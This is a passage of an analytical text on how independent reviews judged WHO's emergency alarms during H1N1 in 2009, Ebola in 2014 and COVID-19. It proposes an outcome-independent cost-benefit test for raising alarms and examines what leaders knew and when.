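Doshi argues that both sides overlooked the important change. WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza, only its phases, and it had changed how new a virus had to be to meet the phase definitions. The 2005 guidelines required a new subtype of influenza, which the 2009 virus was not, while the 2009 guidelines required only a new "reassortant", a virus that combines genes from existing ones. The critics were therefore right that the criteria had changed, but they focused on the wrong change and had no good evidence that WHO changed the criteria in order to declare this pandemic.

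### Did vaccine makers influence the decision?

To look for commercial influence, the committee interviewed WHO staff, members of its advisory bodies and people from the industry, and read internal documents. It also emailed the members of the Emergency Committee. Eight of the 15 replied, as did one adviser. None had noticed pressure from third parties. None thought the announcement of Phase 6 was premature, and some thought it came too late.

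John Mackenzie, the chair, testified that several countries had made "quite an impassioned plea" to the Health Assembly in May 2009 against moving to Phase 6 before there was good evidence of sustained transmission in more countries. In its report, the committee concluded that WHO had delayed until such spread was undeniable. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions, and it attributed the early alarm to the cautious ethos of public health.

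The replies are only moderately good evidence, since nearly half the members did not answer and the rest were describing their own conduct. The delay is more persuasive. If WHO had been working for the vaccine makers, it would have had little reason to put off the announcement that activated their contracts, and the only lobbying Mackenzie described came from governments that wanted WHO to wait. The delay does not rule out a slower kind of influence, in which experts who have worked with drug companies for years come to share the industry's view of how much influenza matters. The committee said it "found no evidence of malfeasance", which is a weaker claim than saying none took place.

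The committee was more critical of WHO's secrecy. Five members of the Emergency Committee and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, but it did not publish them or the members' names until the pandemic was over.

Mackenzie defended the anonymity because during SARS he had seen drug companies, diagnostic test makers and governments pressure experts. Of the nine people who replied to the committee's email, five favoured publishing the names and four did not. The committee decided that WHO should have published them from the start. It reasoned that anonymity suits a one-day expert meeting, but this group served for more than 15 months while suspicions grew.

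It also criticized WHO because Chan consulted only three of the Emergency Committee's officers, not the full membership, before the move to Phase 5, and because WHO took almost five months to reply to the first allegations that it was favouring the industry.

### What the review left open

PACE and the *BMJ* had made their criticisms before the committee reported, but Doshi was able to respond to its draft. He objected that the committee wanted WHO to measure severity while still defining a pandemic by spread alone. Governments keep special plans for pandemics because they expect them to be worse than seasonal influenza. If the word "pandemic" no longer implies this, he argues, the reason for separate plans is in doubt.

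Doshi also thought the draft too vague about who should advise the Director-General. The committee had asked for an "appropriate spectrum of expertise" without specifying whether this included general practitioners, health economists or others from outside the influenza field. Doshi supported this criticism by quoting Fineberg, whose committee had written the draft. Three decades earlier, in a study of the United States' 1976 swine flu programme, Fineberg and Richard Neustadt had warned of "group think" in the "influenza fraternity". In its final report, the committee asked for specialists in risk communication and in systematic reviews of research, but it did not mention economists.

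PACE's complaint that WHO was slow to revise its position also went largely unanswered. The Emergency Committee was still advising countries to stay vigilant in June 2010, and the Review Committee did not list the length of the alert among WHO's shortcomings.

The largest gap in the review was that it never compared the danger, which it examined at length, with the cost of the response. In his preface, Fineberg ruled out any evaluation of the response's cost-effectiveness. But an overreaction is a response that costs too much for the danger it addresses, so the committee could clear WHO of dishonesty without settling whether the alarm had been worth raising.

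### A test that does not depend on the outcome

A fair reviewer needs a standard that he or she could have applied on the day of the decision. Let *p* be the probability, on the information then available, that a disaster is coming. Let *L* be the loss that the alarm would prevent if it came, and let *C* be the cost of the alarm, which the world pays in either case. If the disaster would do total damage *D*, staying silent costs *pD* on average. Raising the alarm costs *C* + *p*(*D* − *L*), because the alarm has its price and some damage still gets through. The alarm is the better choice when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

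*pL* > *C*

The figures in this example are invented. A new virus has a 10 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe. An early alarm costs $4 billion whether or not the catastrophe comes, and prevents $100 billion of losses if it does. The expected loss prevented, *pL*, is $10 billion, well above the cost, *C*, so the head should raise the alarm. Nine times in ten the catastrophe will not come, and the $4 billion will look like waste. But over ten such outbreaks, always raising the alarm costs $40 billion and prevents an average of $100 billion in losses. A head who never raises it will therefore look sensible nine times in ten, even though that policy loses $60 billion more on average.

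A reviewer who judged these alarms by their outcomes would condemn nine correct decisions out of ten, and would also praise some bad ones. If the chance of catastrophe were only 1 percent, *pL* would be $1 billion and the alarm would not be worth its cost. But in the rare case where the catastrophe came, a head who had raised the alarm anyway would seem to have had remarkable foresight.

Outcomes are also weak evidence of whether the head estimated the risk well. A harmless ending is 90 percent likely if the true probability of disaster was 10 percent, and 99 percent likely if it was 1 percent, so it barely helps reviewers distinguish between the two. A longer record would help, but WHO's reviewers in 2011 had a record of only one PHEIC. Even ten alarms in a row, each with a 10 percent chance of disaster, would have about a 35 percent chance of all ending harmlessly.

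The test also shows that WHO made several decisions in 2009. When it declared the PHEIC on 25 April, the reports from Mexico were frightening, and it recommended stepping up surveillance, which was inexpensive. The declaration passes the test on almost any reasonable figures, even after adding the losses Mexico suffered when other countries cancelled flights and banned its pork.

Phase 6 is a harder case because it activated vaccine contracts when WHO itself was calling the pandemic moderate. The argument for declaring it then is that vaccine takes months to make. The first doses were ready only in late September, about 20 weeks after scientists isolated the virus, so a government that waited to learn how severe the disease was would have received its vaccine too late for much of the epidemic. Waiting lowers *L*, and if an organization's head waits for certainty, the alarm may come too late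 to prevent anything.

The committee's complaint about severity also fits the test, because a clear severity rating alongside Phase 6 would have let governments scale their purchases to the danger, reducing *C* while keeping most of *L*. A reviewer should therefore compare the alarm with the other warnings the head could have given, not only with silence. The reviewer should also repeat the calculation as the facts change, because an alarm that was right in June may no longer be worth its cost by the following spring.

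### The limits of the test

The main difficulty is that people disagree about *p* and *L*. The committee counted four influenza pandemics since 1918 and warned that this was too few to conclude even whether they were becoming milder. In the example, the alarm is justified at any probability above 4 percent. One competent expert might estimate 2 percent and another 10, and so reach opposite verdicts, and the outcome would not show which of them was right.

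A head who imagines a bad enough disaster can justify almost any alarm. If the feared loss, *L*, is $10 trillion, a $4 billion alarm passes the test at a probability of 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500, and nobody can estimate the risk of a novel event that finely. The maxim that it is better to err on the side of safety can also justify almost any alarm, since it leaves out *C*.

*C* and *L* should include only what the alarm itself changed, which is hard to isolate. European countries were already carrying out their pandemic plans when Chan declared Phase 5, and Poland's refusal to buy vaccine shows that the declaration did not force anyone to spend money. Adding up gains and losses also hides who gained and who lost. Mexican pig farmers lost exports so that people elsewhere could have an earlier warning, and they are not compensated even if the total is positive.

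Reviewers can still use the test if they ask for ranges instead of single figures and check whether the decision was justified across the estimates that informed people defended at the time. To do this, they need records made before the outcome was known. The committee praised WHO's Event Management System, an internal database, because when staff use it consistently, they leave a record that links each decision to the information then available. If an organization's head also wrote down rough estimates of *p*, *L* and *C* when deciding whether to raise an alarm, later reviewers would have better evidence than memories.

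The test does not cover honesty or procedure. An alarm can be worth its cost even if some of the people who recommended it had a financial interest in raising it. But when nobody can verify *p* or *L* afterwards, an adviser with such an interest can more easily bias the estimate, so a reviewer has more reason to ask who the advisers were and who paid them.

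## Judging a late alarm: Ebola in West Africa, 2014

WHO had been accused of overreacting to influenza, but in 2014 it was accused of responding too slowly to Ebola. It received its first report of Ebola in Guinea in March but did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. By the standard that protected WHO in 2011, this toll alone cannot prove that the delay was wrong. A fair reviewer has to ask what WHO's leaders knew at each point before August, and what good and harm an earlier alarm would have done.

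### March to May: the first warnings

Much of the public evidence comes from internal emails and memos that the Associated Press (AP) obtained and reported in March 2015, in CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014 in a two-sentence notice on its website. Two days later, a memo to its regional director for Africa, Luis Sambo, gave reasons for alarm. Guinea had never had the disease, health workers were dying, and there were reports of infections from Liberia and Sierra Leone. The virus had also reached Guinea's capital, Conakry. Sylvie Briand, who headed WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, later recalled that staff had worried from the start that it could spread from there.

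Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical aid group treating patients in Guinea, called the outbreak unprecedented. In early April, WHO spokesman Gregory Hartl told reporters that it was no different from previous outbreaks. But WHO also used the word "unprecedented" at a press conference that month, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which found that no international mobilization followed.

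By mid-April at least 100 people had died in Guinea. Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, asked Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders in an email with the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Ndihokubwayo wrote that the known cases were "the tip of an iceberg". Stella Chungong, another WHO official, called for a drastic change of course. WHO sent Pierre Formenty, its top Ebola specialist, to the region. Formenty concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden, because teams in Conakry were finding patients all over the city with no known link to other cases.

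In May the reported numbers improved. Liberia had recorded no new case since early April, and as late as 18 May WHO suggested the outbreak was under control, according to *How the World's Top Health Body Allowed Ebola to Spiral Out of Control* (2014), a Bloomberg investigation. The figures were misleading because families were hiding the sick and Guinea's health ministry passed on only confirmed cases, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Formenty believed the ministry wanted to reassure foreigners working in the country's mines. A government spokesman denied that Guinea had ever hidden the scale of the outbreak. An official in Geneva who saw only the May totals could reasonably have thought the epidemic was ending, but WHO's own teams had known since April that the totals were incomplete.

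### June: officials advise against an alarm

By early June this was the largest Ebola outbreak on record, exceeding the 425 cases in Uganda in 2000. WHO was also dealing with polio, which Chan had declared a PHEIC in May, and with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a new disease that had killed about 200 people. At a meeting in Geneva on 2 June, the scientist Stéphane Hugonnet described the organization as "overwhelmed with outbreaks".

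On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Briand by email that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a PHEIC, and asked for her advice. Briand answered the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. She saw it as a "last resort" and preferred other diplomatic means for the time being. On 10 June she sent Chan a memo together with other officials, including Keiji Fukuda, who had defended the influenza alarm before European parliamentarians in 2010. They warned that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. But they also described a declaration, and even a meeting of the Emergency Committee, as a possible "hostile act".

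Briand had good reason to fear the consequences of a declaration. She told AP that for a developing country it was a sort of "death warrant". After the August declaration, more than 40 countries did impose travel or trade measures that WHO had not recommended, and these kept health workers, supplies and business out of the region. In terms of the test for the influenza alarm, the officials were right that *C*, the cost of raising the alarm, was high. But the passages that AP published do not estimate the harm from waiting, which grows every week while an infection is spreading.

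### The last six weeks

On 21 June MSF announced that the epidemic was out of control. Three days later Formenty presented the latest figures in Geneva to the steering committee of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, through which WHO draws on outside experts. WHO had deployed more than 400 people, but there were over 500 cases and 338 deaths, and new infections were doubling every 24 days. At that rate, new infections would more than triple in the 45 days before WHO declared the emergency.

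Bruce Aylward, WHO's assistant director-general for polio and emergencies, emailed Chan at once. Two people who described the email to Bloomberg said he wrote that groups on the ground were "begging WHO to lead". Chan called her team leaders together and asked why none of them had told her. Nobody answered. NDTV reported that five days after Aylward's email, the expert network sent her a six-page letter about severe shortcomings in WHO's response. Chan took personal charge of the Ebola plan, began to replace the heads of WHO's offices in the three countries, and told Sambo to organize an urgent meeting with officials from the region.

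Chan still did not convene the Emergency Committee. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its own emergency centre on 9 July. Late that month a passenger with Ebola flew from Liberia to Nigeria, and Chan raised the outbreak to the top grade of WHO's internal scale. On 30 July Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, met Chan in Geneva. By Liu's account, she told Chan that she had the authority to declare an emergency and needed "to step up to the plate". The committee met the following week, and Chan declared the PHEIC on 8 August.

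Large-scale help was slow to arrive. The United States announced that it would send 3,000 troops only in mid-September, as Bloomberg's *Ebola Is Katrina Moment for WHO's Chan Hobbled by Budget* reported, more than five weeks after the declaration. This partly supports Aylward's argument that an earlier PHEIC would not have been enough, because other countries' first reaction was to restrict travel. Matthieu Kamwa, WHO's representative in the Democratic Republic of Congo during a 2008 Ebola outbreak, believes that an earlier alarm would have saved lives. The panel sided with Kamwa, calling the delay unjustifiable, but never estimated how many lives an earlier declaration might have saved.

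### How the panel explained the delay

WHO had given its own explanation before the panel began work. In March 2015 its spokeswoman Margaret Harris told AP that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misread the leaked documents. CTV News also reported on internal talking points in which WHO staff argued that the borders between the three countries were so porous that spread among them did not justify a PHEIC. In their view, the relevant risk was to countries without such constant traffic, and it appeared only with the flight to Nigeria. Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, found it strange to deny that an epidemic in three countries was international. The treaty's definition supports him, since it refers to a risk to other states and makes no exception for neighbours with busy borders. The officials who wrote to Chan on 10 June had also named three more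 countries where Ebola might spread next.

In its final report, in July 2015, the panel rejected WHO's denial and attributed the delay partly to politics in the affected countries and inside WHO. Some national authorities had at first denied the extent of the outbreak and feared that openness would hurt their economies. WHO officials were reluctant to challenge governments, worried about trade, and remembered the criticism over influenza. They also lacked data, because the organizations involved used conflicting definitions of a case and would not share their figures. WHO's staff were used to setting technical standards, not to running several large emergencies at once or confronting member states. Weak health systems and hidden cases made the risk hard to assess. Other governments ignored the warnings, partly because earlier Ebola outbreaks had stayed small and partly because there was no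 formal alert below a PHEIC.

All of these causes are plausible, but the panel did not rank them or connect any of them to a particular decision. Their relative weight matters in judging the people in charge. Poor data would partly excuse an official who waited, but fear of offending a government would not, because the treaty lets the Director-General declare an emergency over a state's objection. The emails mainly suggest fear of giving offense. In the passages AP published, Briand argued to Manga that a declaration would do harm and no good, and did not say that she lacked the figures to judge.

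The panel also called the delay "unjustifiable" and the worry about the affected countries' economies "understandable". Both can be true if the danger clearly outweighed the economic damage, but the panel never compared the two.

### How the reviews worded blame

The panel criticized the decision more harshly in its final report than in its first, but no longer raised the responsibility of individuals. In the first report, published in May as WHO's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), the members acknowledged that individuals might bear responsibility for WHO's handling of the outbreak, but thought it necessary to correct the structural causes. They also wrote that it was "still unclear" to them why warnings between May and July had not led to an adequate response. The final report omits both passages and adds the words "unjustifiable" and "courageous".

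The panel criticized "the Director-General and the WHO Secretariat" for lacking courage. Chan was Director-General in 2014, so the panel was plainly criticizing her, but by adding the Secretariat it spread the criticism over some 7,000 employees. Journalists interpreted this wording in opposite ways. CTV News carried an AP story saying that the panel had blamed no individual, while Akst, in *WHO Unfit for Public Health Emergency*, reported that it had specifically called out Chan.

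When reporters asked Barbara Stocking, the panel's chair, in May whether Chan bore personal responsibility, she avoided the question and replied that "the world failed", according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). Chan had said something similar five months earlier, when she told the BBC that "the whole world, including WHO" had failed to see what was unfolding (Larson, 2014, *'We were slow': WHO admits mistakes in Ebola response*). In its written response to the final report, WHO thanked the panel and discussed an intermediate alert, an emergency workforce and a contingency fund, but did not address the finding that its delay had been unjustifiable.

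The Harvard–LSHTM panel was blunter. When the panel published its report in November 2015, co-chair Ashish Jha called WHO's delay in sounding the alarm "the most egregious failure". In LSHTM's *Independent panel of global experts calls for critical reforms to prevent future pandemics*, Jha also said that people at WHO had known by the spring of 2014 that the outbreak was getting out of control. The interim panel had avoided such claims about who knew what, though Jha did not identify the people either.

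The other two reviews covered the decision in less depth. The UN High-level Panel concentrated on future crises and warned readers not to treat its report as a critique of the Ebola response, since other reviewers were technically better qualified to write one. The remit of the IHR Review Committee on Ebola included the PHEIC declaration, as its chair explained in the *Progress report on the Role of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), but its task was to assess how effective the regulations had been. In its final report, which WHO sent to the Health Assembly in May 2016, the committee concluded that the failures came from poor implementation of the treaty and not from its text. This conclusion faults the people and governments who were supposed to apply the rules, without singling out any of them.

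Jha's self-appointed panel made the most direct accusation, although it had no access to WHO's files. Its independence may have made it easier to be blunt, and by November 2015 it could also draw on the leaked emails and the interim panel's findings.

### What Chan knew, and when

Experienced staff at WHO headquarters and in its Africa office had warned that the outbreak was serious. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel concluded that either these warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not recognize their significance. The first would be a fault in WHO's reporting lines, and the second a mistake by the leaders themselves. The panel's list of causes also suggests that the leaders may have understood the warnings but waited because they feared the political and economic consequences.

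Chan gave several accounts of her part. In September 2014 she presented the timing of the alarm to Bloomberg as hers to judge. She said WHO had acted first at country level and then across the region, and that she had told colleagues she would sound an alert if this did not bring the outbreak under control. In October she told Bloomberg that she had not been "fully informed" and had learned the scale of the crisis only from a late-June memo about her local team's failings. In March 2015 she told an audience in London that the first sign of a possible global emergency had been the flight to Nigeria in late July.

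These accounts may be compatible, since a Director-General can know that an outbreak is large without expecting it to spread across the world. But the 10 June memo to Chan is hard to reconcile with the last two, because it had already named the countries the virus might reach next and discussed declaring an emergency.

An internal WHO draft, which AP obtained in October 2014, supports Chan less than it first seems to. According to TIME, the draft described the bad news that reached her in late June as "the first news of this sort to reach her" and added that she was shocked. That news was about WHO's poor performance in West Africa, so Chan could have read the earlier memo about the epidemic and still have been shocked to learn how badly her own staff were coping.

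Some of the evidence counts in Chan's favour. AP did not establish that she had read the memo of 10 June, in which her own senior specialists advised her to treat the outbreak as a regional problem. Accepting their bad advice is a lesser fault than ignoring good advice. But even by her October account, she knew the scale of the crisis by the end of June, so ignorance cannot explain the delay of five weeks or more that followed.

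The interim panel was well placed to settle much of this. It met Chan and her assistant directors-general and could read internal documents, and AP had publicly described the memo before the panel first met. Yet the panel mentioned leaked documents only to complain that they had made WHO's communication harder. Its final report does not mention the memo or give the date when any warning reached Chan. The panel established that WHO had waited too long, partly for political reasons, but not what Chan herself knew or when she knew it.

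### Whether the alarm had to be all or nothing

The panel partly blamed the treaty, which gives the Director-General no option between declaring a PHEIC and not declaring one. Stocking told CMAJ (2015) that this yes-or-no decision was difficult, and that by the time it was made the world was "too far in". The panel suggested an intermediate level of alert, which MSF also wanted.

In *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, David Fidler (2015) objects that Chan could have issued a milder warning. A Director-General can convene the Emergency Committee without declaring an emergency, and the meeting alone is enough to warn governments that a disease is serious. Chan had done this for MERS since 2013, and by July 2015 the MERS committee had met nine times without a declaration. Fidler argues that because the panel focused on the declaration, it never explained why she had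 not called a meeting on Ebola before August.

Fidler is right about the law, and his objection exposes a gap in the panel's reasoning. A committee meeting would have been a less drastic warning than a PHEIC, and reviewers should have compared it with giving no warning. The memo of 10 June strengthens his case because it shows that senior officials had considered a meeting and saw the same danger in it.

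But the memo also gives reason to doubt that the panel's remedy, an intermediate alert, would work. Officials who feared that a committee meeting would look hostile might well fear the same of an intermediate alert, and would then hesitate to issue that too. Regular use might remove the stigma of a lower alert, as it perhaps had for the MERS meetings. The panel also asked the IHR Review Committee to set time limits for decisions. The treaty had no deadline, so a time limit would constrain a reluctant Director-General more than an extra level of alert would.

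Fidler's second objection concerns the travel bans. The panel wanted the IHR committee to consider sanctions against governments that went beyond WHO's recommendations, and cited the World Trade Organization as a precedent. Fidler replies that trade rules do not cover most restrictions on the movement of people, and that the influenza committee's 2011 complaint about the lack of sanctions had led to nothing. He sees the IHR as a bargain in which states refrain from excessive restrictions while WHO and the affected countries do their part before and during an outbreak. In 2014 WHO and the affected countries failed to do their part, which gave other governments less reason to keep to the rules. If Fidler is right, the late alarm helped provoke the overreaction that WHO's officials had cited as a reason to wait.

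### Whether avoiding blame brought franker answers

Stocking said in July 2015 that the panel had not set out to blame anyone. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee who sat on the Emergency Committee for Ebola, was unimpressed. "A system is not made of tables and chairs, it's made of people," he told AP, and he pointed out that the panel had not recommended sanctions against any staff member.

The usual argument for a learning review is that people speak to it more frankly, and this case gives that argument some support. The panel reported that WHO staff had spoken "informally and openly" with its members, and some of its findings probably depended on this. Few employees would willingly tell an inquiry with disciplinary powers that their organization discourages critical discussion with senior leaders, or that those leaders seemed to hope for a solution through "good diplomacy".

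Reviewers also had good reason to look beyond individuals. Several senior officials had endorsed the same advice, and another Director-General would have faced the same governments with the same depleted staff. After budget cuts, WHO's Africa office had fewer than 10 core staff for outbreaks and emergencies across the region. A report that blamed only Chan would have suited the member states that had kept WHO's budget down.

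However, the promise of a blame-free review produced little published evidence about the decision itself. The final report does not date any internal warnings or describe the discussions of June 2014. Journalists reconstructed the dates and discussions from leaked documents and from people who spoke without the protection of a review. AP later complained, in a story carried by Medical Xpress (2015), that the panel had not mentioned the logistical failures AP had uncovered. The complaint is slightly unfair, because the panel did report that country offices were frustrated by slow or missing emergency funds. But it gave no examples, whereas Bloomberg's sources described $500,000 held up by bureaucracy and medics who could not deploy because they had no visas.

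Candid interviews may still have improved the panel's understanding. Its members were bound by non-disclosure agreements and may have learned more than they could publish, but governments had to judge WHO by the published report.

The panel also said little about some structural causes, which is harder to defend in a review meant to draw lessons. WHO's regional directors are chosen by secret vote, not by the Director-General. In October 2014 Julio Frenk, then dean of Harvard's school of public health, criticized this arrangement to Bloomberg and complained of "a lot of political manipulation". WHO's leaked draft likewise blamed "politically motivated appointments" in the Africa region. Frenk joined the panel a few months later, but its final report does not discuss how regional directors are chosen.

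The missing chronology also made it harder to learn from the delay. If the warnings never reached Chan, WHO needed better reporting lines. If she received them but misjudged them, she needed better advisers. If she understood them but feared how governments would react, neither change would have helped much, and a deadline or stronger political backing for an unwelcome decision might have helped more. The panel proposed changes of all these kinds without establishing which fault had mattered most.

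Reviewers can protect their witnesses and still give an account of what an organization's head did. The panel could have left out the names of junior staff and published a dated list of the warnings that reached Chan's office, taken from the memos and emails. The case for discretion is weakest for the Director-General, because the treaty gives the decision to that official alone. A head who expects such scrutiny may speak guardedly, and reviewers need the head's evidence more than anyone's. But Chan had already given her version to the press, and the panel could have checked it against the documents.

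## Reviewing during the emergency: COVID-19

The Ebola panel began when that epidemic was already shrinking, but the COVID-19 reviewers started in September 2020, before the pandemic's deadliest months. When they reported in May 2021, the disease was still killing more than 10,000 people a day. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, whose decisions they had to judge, was still directing WHO's response and was free to seek a second term.

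### What changes when the emergency continues

Findings are less certain when a review takes place during the emergency. The *Second report on progress* (2021), which the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response sent to WHO's Executive Board in January, called its observations provisional because the Panel's inquiries were incomplete and the pandemic was still evolving. The Panel's final report had the same weakness. It compared the policies of 28 countries up to March 2021 and counted Thailand and Viet Nam among those that had contained the virus. Within months, the Delta variant had caused large epidemics in both countries.

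Reviewers who work during an emergency also become advisers. *COVID-19*, the May 2021 final report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set out urgent advice before its account of what had gone wrong. The panel asked rich countries to provide at least a billion vaccine doses to 92 poorer ones by September, and asked WHO for a plan with targets and dates for ending the pandemic. Such advice might save lives during the emergency, which a review held afterwards cannot do. But the advice depended on the goodwill of the same governments and officials whose conduct the panel was examining.

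A harsh verdict on a serving head of WHO may weaken confidence in the organization's advice just when governments need to follow it. Silence is also risky, because a head who made a serious mistake in the first month of the emergency will still be making the decisions in the eighteenth.

### The panel's method and its chronology

Some of the panel's 13 members had been involved in emergency decisions. Joanne Liu had pressed Margaret Chan to declare the Ebola emergency in 2014. Zhong Nanshan had led the Chinese experts who announced on television on 20 January 2020 that the virus was passing between people, and Preeti Sudan had been India's health secretary in the pandemic's first months. Zhong and Sudan were therefore reviewing a period in which they had held responsibility. Harvey Fineberg had objected to this kind of double role in 2010.

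The Independent Panel had conducted almost 100 interviews by January 2021. It also held 15 expert round tables, commissioned background papers and requested documents from WHO. Its most useful product was a chronology from December 2019 to the end of March 2020, built from published studies, governments' submissions, interviews in China and elsewhere, and WHO's internal documents and correspondence. The online version, unlike anything the Ebola panel had published, separates evidence available at the time from evidence that emerged later, and sets both beside the actions of governments and international bodies. Readers can therefore check what an official could have known on a given day.

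The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's figures do not always agree. For 23 January, the day Wuhan went into lockdown, its final report gives 830 cases and 25 deaths, while its companion narrative, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives 581 and 17. The two counts may come from different hours or successive days, but in an outbreak growing that fast, a day's difference affects how alarming the situation looked to decision-makers.

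### What WHO told governments in January

WHO learned of the outbreak from three sources on 31 December 2019. Its office in China saw a bulletin from Wuhan's health commission about 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, its monitoring system picked up a translated news report, and health authorities in Taiwan emailed to ask about the same news. WHO's regional office asked China for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. The panel called this early work "rapid and assiduous".

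It was more critical of how WHO described the risk. WHO warned that the virus might spread between people and advised health workers to protect themselves, but until 19 January it kept reporting that there was no definitive evidence of such spread. On 14 January it passed on China's preliminary finding of no clear evidence, although by WHO's own later account (UN News, 2020), its experts had told a press briefing earlier that day that human-to-human transmission was likely. WHO explained that it posts countries' reports as it receives them.

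The panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people. It wanted this precaution applied to any new respiratory pathogen unless there was specific evidence against such spread. The assumption will sometimes be wrong. MERS, also caused by a coronavirus new to humans, has never spread in a sustained way through the general population. But masks for nurses and isolation for patients are a small burden compared with an epidemic, so by the test used for the influenza alarm, they are worthwhile even when the probability of spread is fairly low.

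### Whether WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier

Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January. By then Thailand and Japan had confirmed cases in travellers, and Chinese experts had announced that health workers were among the infected. Over two days of meetings, the members could not agree on whether to recommend a PHEIC, and they asked to meet again within 10 days. Tedros flew to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping. On 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, the committee recommended a PHEIC and Tedros declared one.

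In its final report, the panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. It briefly cited four conditions, of which an event must meet two: serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Under the IHR, those conditions decide whether a state must notify WHO. The Director-General takes them into account, but the test for a PHEIC is the treaty's own definition. The outbreak also fits that definition, since a new disease had reached at least two other countries, and on 23 January China sealed off a city of about 11 million people.

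The panel was vaguer about who could have acted. It wrote that the Director-General has final authority "if a PHEIC is recommended", which makes the committee's support sound like a precondition. That support is not required, so Tedros could lawfully have declared an emergency on 23 January even though the members were split. Whether he should have is a harder question, which the panel did not discuss. Acting without the committee's agreement invites the accusation that the declaration is political, but waiting for agreement lets the most doubtful experts block it.

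In January 2021, the panel said it was "not clear" why the Emergency Committee had not met until the third week of January 2020, or why it had failed to agree on declaring an emergency. PBS, reporting on the interim findings, identified the timing of the declaration as one of the experts' main questions. The panel had access to people who could answer, including Didier Houssin, who chaired the Emergency Committee and had previously chaired the IHR Review Committee on Ebola. It thanked him among the experts who had contributed to its interviews and discussions. Yet the panel answered neither question in its final account of the declaration.

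In its timeline, WHO attributes the disagreement to the evidence available at the time. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves open what evidence was missing and whether anyone had withheld it.

How much harm the extra week did is also uncertain. China's confirmed cases rose from several hundred on 23 January to 20,471 in the figures Tedros gave on 4 February, though some of the increase must reflect better testing. The virus could spread a great deal in a week, but most governments did little even after the declaration. Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) cites a suggestion by WHO's former legal counsel that a PHEIC may not be an effective way to prompt governments to act. Two of the panel's findings are therefore in tension, because the more completely governments ignored the alarm of 30 January, the less an alarm on 23 January would have achieved.

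### February 2020

When the Emergency Committee recommended the PHEIC, it said that countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of governments began a comprehensive response. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It attributed the inaction to most governments not sufficiently appreciating the threat or knowing how to respond, and to waiting seeming cheaper than acting while the consequences remained uncertain.

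The comparison of 28 countries supports this finding, since those that acted early generally did much better. However, the panel chose the countries by their death rates, to represent the best, worst and median. Many of the early movers had also been through SARS or MERS and rebuilt their health agencies afterwards, so it is hard to separate the benefit of acting in February from that of years of preparation.

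The panel was also more certain than its own principles allowed. It called the loss of February "glaringly obvious", though its companion narrative warned against the temptation to call it "obvious" what people should have done at each stage. On 4 February fewer than 1 percent of the confirmed cases WHO reported were outside China. Ministers could read that figure as a last chance to contain the virus, as the panel did, or, more complacently, as a sign that the outbreak was China's problem. Most countries were testing only people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan, so they were bound to miss local spread.

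WHO's own record in February was mixed. Early in the month, Tedros warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits. But WHO did not describe COVID-19 as a pandemic until 11 March, when countries had reported 118,000 cases. The word had no legal force under the regulations then in effect, yet many governments acted only after WHO used it. The panel asked in its interim report whether using the word earlier would have helped. Its final report describes growing calls for WHO to use the word but does not answer that question.

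The panel counted 330 technical guidance documents issued by WHO and its regional offices between January and mid-November 2020, and more than 570 from other public health bodies. It feared that this volume had left countries without clear priorities.

### The Director-General, the rules and the governments

The panel judged governments most harshly. It wrote that the countries with the poorest results had devalued science, denied the danger and delayed. It named none of them in that passage, although it named six countries that had pursued aggressive containment. It also criticized governments collectively, finding that WHO's Executive Board had failed to act as an executive body during the pandemic.

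The panel's treatment of China became milder over time. In January 2021 it said that Chinese local and national authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* described a "rocky reception" from Beijing. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, would not comment further on China and promised a fuller chronology. The final report's account of those weeks praises Wuhan's doctors and does not repeat the criticism. The companion narrative does mention that Wuhan had few restrictions on movement before 23 January and that information about cases came too slowly. Beijing's reaction may not explain the change, since the panel generally avoided naming governments that had failed.

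The panel blamed the IHR for much of the delay. It called them a "conservative instrument" with a bias towards inaction, because WHO had to wait for evidence before it could act. It even suggested that the 2005 revision had added steps that a Director-General must complete before responding to an emergency. The speed of the SARS alert in 2003, before the revision, gives this view some support.

In a later *Lancet* paper, members of the panel's secretariat and others compared the chronology with each state's duties under the treaty. Sudhvir Singh, the lead author and an adviser to Clark, said in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021) that some of these duties were too imprecise. *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's summary of the paper, reports that it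 also found the declaration of the PHEIC, in hindsight, not precautionary enough. The paper develops the panel's case but, because it uses the panel's own evidence, does not independently confirm it.

The rules explain the slow flow of information better than the date of the declaration. The required consultation with China need not have delayed Tedros by more than two days, so it does not explain why he did not convene the Emergency Committee until 22 January.

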